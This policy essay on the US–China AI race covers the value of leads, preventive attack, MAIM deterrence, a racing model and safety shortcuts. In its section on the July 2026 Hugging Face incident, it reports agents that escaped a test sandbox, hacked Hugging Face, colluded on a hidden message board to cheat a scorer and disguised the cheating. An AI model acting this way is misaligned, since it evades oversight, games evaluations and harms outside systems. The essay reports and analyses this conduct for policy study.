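If using AI matters more than inventing it, the question of who leads has no single answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists twelve things a country can lead in, including cyber defence, robotics, consumer adoption and technical education, and points out that different countries can lead in different ones. He agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. But he wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to explain what China could do with it, whether the advantage exists outside a benchmark, whether it would defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it would survive the next model release.

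Mythos Preview did well on the first of these questions, since it found real bugs in a real browser. It did badly on the last if GPT-5.5 was indeed as good. Drone warfare depends less on model quality, so China could win a drone war with slightly worse AI and many more drones.

The writer Dan Wang, quoted in Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* for the Lowy Institute, would replace "winning the AI race" with winning "the AI future". To do that, the United States would need to generate more electricity, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. If it doesn't, Wang thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. Roggeveen compares AI with nuclear weapons, where being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Whether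 AI is a race depends on which of those conflicts the present rivalry resembles, and on whether AI will be a weapon that outclasses nuclear ones, which it would not be if capability levels off.

Graylin thinks China has understood this better than the United States. He calls the contest a "platform race", won by whoever gets the most people to build on its technology. China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, he says, and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries together. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 new models from them.

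Ding agrees with Graylin about what matters but thinks the United States is ahead on it. He says Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at only half the American rate, and that the American armed forces probably lead the world in drawing on private companies for cloud computing. His evidence concerns an older technology, but it measures business use, which is closer to productivity than download counts are. Graylin's figures on robots and electricity are more impressive because factories will need both. China could be ahead in factories and the United States in offices. The value of each lead would then depend on whether AI changes factory work or office work more.

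Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations is less willing to assume a plateau. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he writes that AI's effect on world politics depends on whether bigger models keep improving at a predictable rate. If they do, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and change everything. He describes today's AI world as bipolar, but says that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal doubts they can catch up if models stay extremely expensive and start to improve themselves. A plateau would give them a much better chance, because the frontier would stop moving. Any US lead would then be over a large group of countries, not just China.

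### The case for staying ahead anyway

Anthropic agrees that the competition has no finish line, but it still wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Part of its argument holds even if no single advantage is decisive. Better AI speeds up research in other fields, such as chips and biotechnology. A country that leads in AI is also a more attractive ally, and allies buy its products and support its rules. If the rivalry lasts decades, many small gains like these could add up to a large one.

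The value of a lead depends on whether the leader only starts earlier or also moves faster. Suppose AI raises a country's annual growth from 2 to 3 per cent. If a lead in models gives the United States that boost seven months before China, its economy gains about 0.6 per cent on China's, and the gain does not grow. If the United States gets the boost and China never adopts AI, the gain grows every year and reaches about 22 per cent after 20 years. Anthropic ranks having the most capable models above adoption, but that ranking is probably the wrong way round if capability levels off.

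Computing power is a stronger part of the reply, because it still matters once the models are equal. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With equally good models, the United States could run about 11 times as many AI workers, as long as there was enough for them to do.

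The chip advantage could last for years but probably not forever. Chips go out of date, so the leader has to keep buying new ones, and China is building its own chip industry. Graylin puts Chinese chipmaking one or two generations behind the best. Ding argues that the case for export controls weakens if AI takes a decade or more to change national power. Controls might push China to become self-sufficient by then, so the United States would have used up its leverage before it mattered most.

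The reply's other strong point is that a plateau may end without warning. Reasoning models more than doubled the pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index after September 2024, and some of the ceilings Ord lists apply to only one method. If the chance of someone finding a way past the ceiling is 5 per cent each year, the chance of it happening within ten years is about 40 per cent. A country that had shut its laboratories and stopped building power stations could then need years to respond.

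Staying ready for a breakthrough is a kind of insurance, and its yearly value is roughly the chance of a breakthrough that year multiplied by the loss that being ready would prevent. If falling years behind would cost a country $1 trillion, a 5 per cent yearly chance justifies spending up to $50 billion a year on staying ready. The country only needs to be able to follow quickly, which is cheaper than staying in front. DeepSeek needed four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. Four months might be too slow if the plateau ended in an intelligence explosion, so people who expect one will want to spend more.

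### Which investments keep their value

Repaired software, power stations, robot factories and trained workers would stay useful after China caught up, as would a faster way to test and approve AI for military use. Cutting the American delay from 20 months to eight would give soldiers AI that is a year more advanced, and a year is more than the current US lead over China on most measures.

Data centres are a riskier investment. Graylin says American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2027. If models stop improving, the companies can still use the data centres to run existing models for customers. The buildings and power connections will last for decades, but the chips will not, so buying too many too early would be expensive. In the CFR interview, Mallaby said many businesses could not yet measure a productivity gain from their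 AI spending, and that building data centres accounted for at least half of American economic growth. If demand fell short, the economic damage would spread well beyond the AI companies.

If capability levels off, the clearest waste would be paying a large premium to get the next model a few months sooner. An enormous training run might add one or two points on Epoch AI's index, and a rival could later reach the same score with much less computing power. A company might still profit from those months, but the country would be hardly any safer. Governments that want to be ready for the end of a plateau would do better to fund many small experiments with different methods, because a larger version of the old method is unlikely to end it.

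## Does racing make sabotage or war more likely?

Racing could frighten the other side into attacking. A country that expects a rival to dominate it permanently has a reason to act while it still can, by hacking the rival's AI laboratories, bribing their staff or even bombing their data centres.

### Why a country might strike first

Suppose that in 2028 Chinese leaders conclude that an American company is a year away from superintelligence. They expect the United States to use it to disarm China, and no American promise can reassure them, because a later president could break it. They also expect their chances of stopping the project to shrink, since better AI will help the company catch spies and block hackers. Even if they would much prefer peace, they might then decide that attacking now is less bad than waiting.

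An attack looks worthwhile to them if

p × s × H > C

where p is the chance of domination if they do nothing, s is the chance that an attack prevents it, H is the harm that domination would do, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation. If H is 100, C is 20 and s is 50 per cent, attacking looks worthwhile once p is above 40 per cent.

All four numbers are beliefs, so the doubts covered earlier about whether AI could find submarines or stop missiles help to keep the peace only if leaders in Beijing and Washington share them. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that, for deterrence, what leaders expect of AGI matters more than how fast it is really coming. A series of RAND exercises offers some evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage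 wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would normally be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, and a training run is not an attack. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive. When Israel struck Egypt's airfields in 1967, Egyptian troops were massing near the border, and Israel defended the attack as pre-emptive. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

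The risk of conflict can grow even if neither side wants a fight. In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond with steps of their own. The problem is worst when countries can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones, which is often the case with AI. For example, a model that finds bugs in American software so that programmers can fix them can also find bugs to exploit in Chinese software.

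### How the case for racing becomes a case for war

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing must also accept that racing carries a serious risk of war. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, Chinese leaders must see an American project as a threat to China's survival, just as Americans would see a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman do not claim that these assumptions are true.

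The attack would not have to be all-out. China could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the United States would not start a nuclear war over them. (Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but by the definitions above it would be preventive.)

They see only three ways for the United States to race without running this risk, and reject them all. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to beat it. The United States might hide its project, but the power supply, the chips and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might refrain from sabotage or war because it thought it could win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that is supposed to leave time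 for safety work.

Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories could make a Chinese attack more likely. Stealing American models is China's main alternative to attacking, and effective security would remove that option. If the work moved to a few secure sites, China would also need to hit fewer targets. But if security is weak enough for Chinese spies to steal the models, China keeps up and the race achieves little.

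The first of the three rejections is the weakest, because the United States might race now and be far ahead by the time Chinese leaders see what is at stake. The present situation is not far from this, since there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is seeking superintelligence to dominate anyone. But a plan that depends on China not noticing is hard to combine with public speeches about winning and global dominance.

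A reason to attack is also not enough to cause a war. Mueller points out that deterrence has to fail too, so Chinese leaders would have to believe that an attack would work and that they could bear the consequences. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This shows that people who accept the game's assumptions readily follow the reasoning for an attack, but the players did not risk losing their own cities, as real leaders would.

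### When nobody knows who is stronger

Rendall and colleagues also describe routes to war that don't require anyone to plan a preventive attack. One arises because AI capability is hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show how good a model is. Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged differed by months depending on the index, even though anyone could soon download the model. With secret military systems, each government could easily believe the measurements that favour its own side.

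Secret cyberattacks make a country more likely to misjudge its own strength. Suppose China has broken into the networks that American forces would use in a war over Taiwan, and the Americans don't know. The United States would enter a crisis thinking it is stronger than it is. China can't correct the mistake without revealing the break-in, which would let the Americans repair the damage. If both sides expect to win, neither has much reason to back down.

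A race would also speed up the use of AI in weapons and leave leaders less time to decide. In a crisis they would have to make sense of huge amounts of AI-generated information, some of it possibly planted by the enemy. A country that was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised not to do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. AI short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary might trick it.

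Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They could not be sure of destroying a rival's AI programme, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might change leaders' minds. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a rival on the verge of permanent dominance would seem a much bigger threat.

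The AI race is probably most dangerous around Taiwan. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the race gives both sides another reason to care who controls it. A crisis there could escalate even if neither government believed in superintelligence.

### Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn the temptation to attack into a deterrent. In their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), every country knows that if it bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but MAIM relies on the threat of preemptive sabotage rather than retaliation after an attack.

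The sabotage would follow a ladder, with each step more visible and more dangerous than the last:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's internal messages, hacking its researchers' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, making chips fail more often, quietly spoiling a training run |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, openly attacking the computers of a data centre or its power plant |
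| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still bribe the staff, hack the computers or sabotage the site during construction.

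Keeping the stand-off stable would take deliberate work. Both sides would need to know the steps of escalation and believe that the other is ready to take them. Both would also have to stay vulnerable to attack, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an understanding not to fortify AI projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Good cyber weapons would make bombing less necessary, and controls on chips would keep large AI projects out of the hands of extremists, whom threats might not deter.

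Each country would also need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, such as data centres that run chatbots. At first it would rely on spies. Later, the two countries might let AI systems inspect their data centres and report only whether each country was following the rules, so that no secrets leaked. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stand-off to last for decades, but they hope it would delay superintelligence until countries had better ways to check on each other.

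The proposal to build data centres far from cities would reduce deaths if one were bombed, but it could also make an attacker more willing to consider bombing one. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, in which a country puts likely targets near civilians so that an attacker has to expect a stronger response.

### Could MAIM work?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the main criticisms. They agree that sabotage needs a trigger, or "red line", and their main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most forecasts it would take months to years, and that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals,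 for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies.

But taking down a power grid is a single dramatic act, whereas companies are handing AI research over to AI gradually, as part of normal business. For example, a Chinese analyst who read the Google DeepMind chief's November remark about recursive self-improvement could not have told whether he meant helpful coding tools or a laboratory that runs itself.

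Poor visibility into a rival's progress increases the risk of sabotage or war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress is harder to monitor than MAIM's proponents admit. The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that bad intelligence could lead a country to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would reduce it.

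*Superintelligence Strategy* is right to call for inspections, but without them mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) makes mistakes more dangerous. During the "missile gap", Americans overestimated Soviet forces for years without attacking, because their deterrent was a threat to retaliate. Under MAIM, overestimating a rival's AI is a reason to sabotage it. Suppose each of two governments has a 3 per cent chance each year of wrongly deciding that the other's AI warrants sabotage, and attacking. The chance of at least one unjustified attack within ten years is then about 46 per cent.

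Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined country. A country that gives up its project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little to lose by carrying on. If the saboteurs have a 90 per cent chance of success, carrying on still leaves a 10 per cent chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. It would push the country towards less alarming methods and force it to spend money on protection, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This could slow a race down, but it would mean real attacks, perhaps many of them, whereas nuclear deterrence succeeds only if nobody has to carry out the threat.

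Each attack could start a larger conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but those efforts escalated. They included covert sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and by June 2025 the United States was openly bombing nuclear sites. China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, of which it has hundreds and Iran had none.

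Covert sabotage could also cause trouble because it is hard to detect. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that countries could reliably tell who had attacked them (Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*). Hendrycks and Khoja say that this does not matter, because a ruined project is ruined whoever did it. But it matters for escalation, because large training runs sometimes fail on their own, and a company that expects sabotage might blame China for an ordinary bug.

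The reply's strongest point is that countries will spy on each other's laboratories and prepare cyberattacks even if MAIM is rejected, and a shared understanding of the escalation ladder would be better than none. It is much less certain that its most extreme steps would add anything except danger. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

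### Would a wide lead prevent an attack?

Some supporters of racing expect a wide American lead to keep the peace, because a rival hopelessly behind will accept terms. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's version of this plan assumes China would let the United States gain such a lead.

A large lead offers some protection. The American AI industry is spread across many companies and sites, so crippling it would take a large attack, and the American armed forces already do a lot to deter one. Mueller also suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results, and count on putting them to better use.

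But China would be patient only as long as it expected to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging the best models.

A lead in AI also can't protect the leader until the leader turns it into working defences. If that takes a year, rivals have a year when they can see what is coming and can still attack the leader's data centres. The wider the lead, the less rivals can expect from their own AI during that year.

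The Cuban missile crisis is a warning against relying on an undisputed lead. By late 1961 the United States knew it was far ahead in long-range missiles, and said so publicly. The next year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians think he did partly to make up the difference. American strength did not prevent the crisis, though it may have helped to end it, since the Soviet Union did not attack and eventually withdrew the missiles.

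### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that moving quickly could make the US–China relationship more stable, because she sees the main danger in the uncertain years before AGI. She compares those years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and reasons that getting through such a period faster would leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake.

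A shorter race lowers the total risk of war only if the faster pace does not raise the yearly risk enough to cancel the benefit. A 1 per cent risk each year for ten years adds up to about 10 per cent, but so does a 5 per cent risk each year for two years. Faster progress gives governments less time to check a worrying report and makes a sudden shift in power more believable.

Kreps also assumes that the race is fairly open, so governments can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. They could track a rival's chips and electricity use without inspecting its code. This openness probably does more to calm the situation than the speed does, but racing discourages it. Kreps recognises that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. If the two governments managed to be that open, a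 slower pace would be safer still, because they would have longer to act on what they learned.

### How likely is an attack?

The most direct research comes from RAND. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) drew up a list of factors that push countries towards preventive war and applied it to three scenarios involving AGI. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a country was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

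The second finding is surprising, because most of the debate is about whether China would attack a leading United States. One likely explanation is that a country with AGI can see what the technology does and may have new weapons, while a country without it can only guess at the effects. If so, winning the race would not end the danger, because American leaders would then have to decide whether to let China catch up. The United States has shown restraint before. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its atomic monopoly, and in the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not.

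History also supports the first finding. Mueller observes that countries often hate or fear each other but have seldom gone to war, especially since 1945, and that leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. The clearest exceptions occur when leaders are desperate. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they thought their position would only get worse, and Chinese leaders might feel the same if they were about to lose a decisive race.

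These are judgements, and they can't give a reliable probability for something that has never happened. Even a low probability of war between nuclear powers would be serious, and the probability depends on opinions that could change quickly. The newsletter Import AI summed up the RAND study's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It warned that people who advise governments could make leaders more willing to attack by explaining how powerful AI might become.

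Smaller attacks are much more likely than war. Stealing files or spoiling a training run takes few resources, can stay secret, and probably won't bring a military response. Mueller warns that a small conflict can still turn into a big one, so governments should not try covert sabotage unless they are ready for the other side to find out.

### If capability levels off

A plateau would remove most of the reason for a major attack. If the chance of domination in the earlier example fell from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected benefit of attacking would fall from 25 to 2.5, far below the 20 that the attacker would lose. The follower would also have a good reason to wait, because it would be catching up.

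Sabotage could still seem worthwhile if the attacker expected to lose little by it. A covert cyberattack with an expected loss of 1 passes the same test even when the benefit is only 2.5. Companies and governments would still want each other's secrets for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and Taiwan would be as contested as before.

A plateau has the opposite effect on the leader, because its advantage would be shrinking. It might feel pressure to use its lead before losing it, for instance by making demands over Taiwan or sabotaging the rival's chip industry. The pressure should be modest if the lead was never decisive, but political leaders who had spent years promising lasting dominance might find that hard to accept.

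The biggest remaining danger is that leaders would not believe that progress had plateaued. Public models might stop improving while companies and armed forces kept their best systems secret, and one laboratory's breakthrough could restart the race. Companies also have good reason to keep predicting breakthroughs, because such predictions attract investment. Mueller thinks the American government has relatively little influence over what people expect of AGI.

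In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack over a rumour of one.

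## Does racing make developers cut corners on safety?

An AI race can end in disaster even if no country attacks another. Testing a model, securing the computers it runs on and correcting its bad behaviour all take time, so a developer that skips some of this work may finish sooner. But finishing first is no advantage if the result is a superintelligence that nobody can control.

### Racing to the precipice

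*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

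A team's payoff is 1 if it builds an AI that works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds an AI that works, where e is the enmity between the teams, or how much each minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by dropping precautions. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

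If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 both take full precautions, and neither knows how capable either team is, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises to about 50.5 per cent, but its AI causes a disaster in 1 per cent of the races it wins. The gain and the loss are both about half a percentage point, so the team has no reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

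If both teams know both capabilities, the more capable team wins, but it must be able to beat a rival that takes no precautions, so it sets its safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.8, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, and with a lead of 0.1 it is 90 per cent. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 42 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, the average risk is 33 per cent, because weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. The formulas give these chances of disaster for this case and three others:

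| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Counterintuitively, information makes the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when teams have none, because a team that doesn't know it is behind, or only just ahead, has less reason to gamble. When teams do have information, sharing it can be safer than keeping it private, as in the third row, where skill counts for less and the teams are not bitter enemies.

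Openness about AI progress could intensify the rivalry between the United States and China as well as calm it. A government that can see its rival's test results may be less likely to attack in a panic, but if the results show a close race, it may also tell its developers to hurry. Openness about precautions would be more useful than openness about capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than each would choose on its own, and each team would then need a way to check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

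Politicians can raise or lower enmity (e). A president who says that losing the race means permanent domination is in effect saying that e is close to 1. In the two-team example, halving e cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent when both teams have full information.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model covers a single race, with no regulators and no small accidents for the teams to learn from. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which was not OpenAI's experience in 2026.

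### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

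OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours and spent the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This work was useless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for the kind of cheating they were trying to hide. Some agents recognised the hacking as unethical and refused to take part.

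Amodei described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective", in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also says Anthropic and other companies have had similar but less severe incidents.

There is some evidence that OpenAI moved too quickly. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security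 measures in response, according to a passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

OpenAI had good safeguards but did not use them on these tests. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Staff also missed warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

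This evidence doesn't prove that competition caused the incident. A company with no competitors can also fail to pass a warning to the right people, and the agreement with OpenAI kept METR and Redwood Research from examining the safeguards. The emails are the best evidence that it did, because they show executives putting a release date ahead of a specific request for better monitoring.

The shortcut did not save time either. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's own policy may have required it to pause development of the models involved. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI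 by weeks to months. Armstrong's model does not include such setbacks, so it may overstate how much a selfish developer gains by being careless, though a company that expects to avoid them will still be tempted to take shortcuts.

### Whom are American companies racing?

The deadline in the OpenAI emails was for a product release, which suggests pressure from customers and other American companies more than from China. The same is true of the "code red" OpenAI declared after Google's Gemini 3 beat its models on major benchmarks and ChatGPT lost active users. Sam Altman told employees to drop everything and fix ChatGPT. The trade publication Built In says OpenAI then rushed out GPT-5.2 despite known risks.

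In Armstrong's model, the leader's behavior depends on its distance from its nearest rival. The best Chinese models are several months behind, so the nearest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company. If all Chinese developers stopped work, OpenAI would still have to compete with Google and Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

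Amodei agrees that commercial competition can start a race to the bottom, but he thinks companies can also start a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

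Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. Anthropic encourages its competitors to copy its safety practices but also to race to superintelligence, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. The hiring example shows that companies will copy a practice that helps them recruit, but not that they would copy one that delays their best product by six months.

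A rule that applied to every American company would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety, because no company would lose customers to a less careful American competitor. The main argument against such a rule is competition with China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify red tape that only Anthropic could navigate. Competition between American companies creates most of the pressure to cut corners, and the rivalry with China makes that pressure politically harder to relieve.

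The suspicion about Anthropic's motives is reasonable. Karpf points out that the company was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a leader gains more than its competitors from a rule that keeps companies in their current positions. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were not in the lead, responded favourably to his call.

A national project would reduce the number of competing teams, but it might also increase the enmity between those that remained. Suppose that four American companies were racing one another and a single Chinese team, and the government merged the four into one. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 as a result, the risk in Armstrong's model would fall only slightly, from 45 to 42 per cent when µ is 2 and everyone knows all the capabilities. The merged team might start with a larger lead than the model assumes, which would make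 it safer.

### What would ordinary safety rules cost?

Whether safety rules would give China the lead depends on how much the rules would slow American companies. Scott Alexander estimated the effect in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The rules he considered, such as California's SB 53, mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

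Alexander estimates that such tests would cost a large company about $25 million and that training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the full cost to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the rules that safety advocates are likely to ask for next, such as outside audits. If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large under these rules.

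Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that measure, a 2 per cent loss sets the United States back three to six days. Even if his estimate is five times too low and the rules cause a 10 per cent loss, the delay is only about two to five weeks. Selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage, because it could shrink the American advantage in new computing power from 10–30 times to about twofold. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, support those sales.

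Some safety rules might lengthen the US lead. Security that stops an AI from copying itself out of a data centre also makes it harder for Chinese spies to copy it, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

Alexander's figure covers paperwork and testing, though. It doesn't cover a rule that makes companies wait, and waiting is what Leavy objects to.

### Can a lead pay for safety?

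Supporters of racing reply that a country far enough ahead has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead partly so that the United States could pause for six months at a dangerous moment. Armstrong's model supports this reasoning. In its two-team example with full information, a team with a lead of 1 or more takes complete precautions, because even a reckless rival couldn't overtake it.

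Parrack, of the research group Forethought, argues that the United States already has enough of a lead to slow down, because its most important advantage is in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, at equal capability, 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. American companies could therefore give up part of their lead to work on safety and still match China's pace of research with a fraction of their chips. Or they could devote twice as much computing power to research as China does, keep extending their lead, and use the rest for safety, security and paying customers.

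These figures depend on export controls continuing to work and on Chinese companies not pooling their chips. Parrack also warns that the lead is close to an illusion while China can steal American models, and lists time to improve security as a benefit of slowing down.

No single company controls the US lead over China. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese company. If Anthropic alone pauses for six months, it will still be a month ahead of the Chinese company but five months behind OpenAI. The United States can use its lead for safety only if its companies slow down together. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but a plan that relies on every company doing so is fragile.

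Racing to build up the lead also brings forward the point when AI becomes dangerous, so researchers have less time before then to learn how to control it. During a six-month pause, they would have better AI to study, but only that time to make up for the lost years.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's answer is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His September essay has three steps:

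1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
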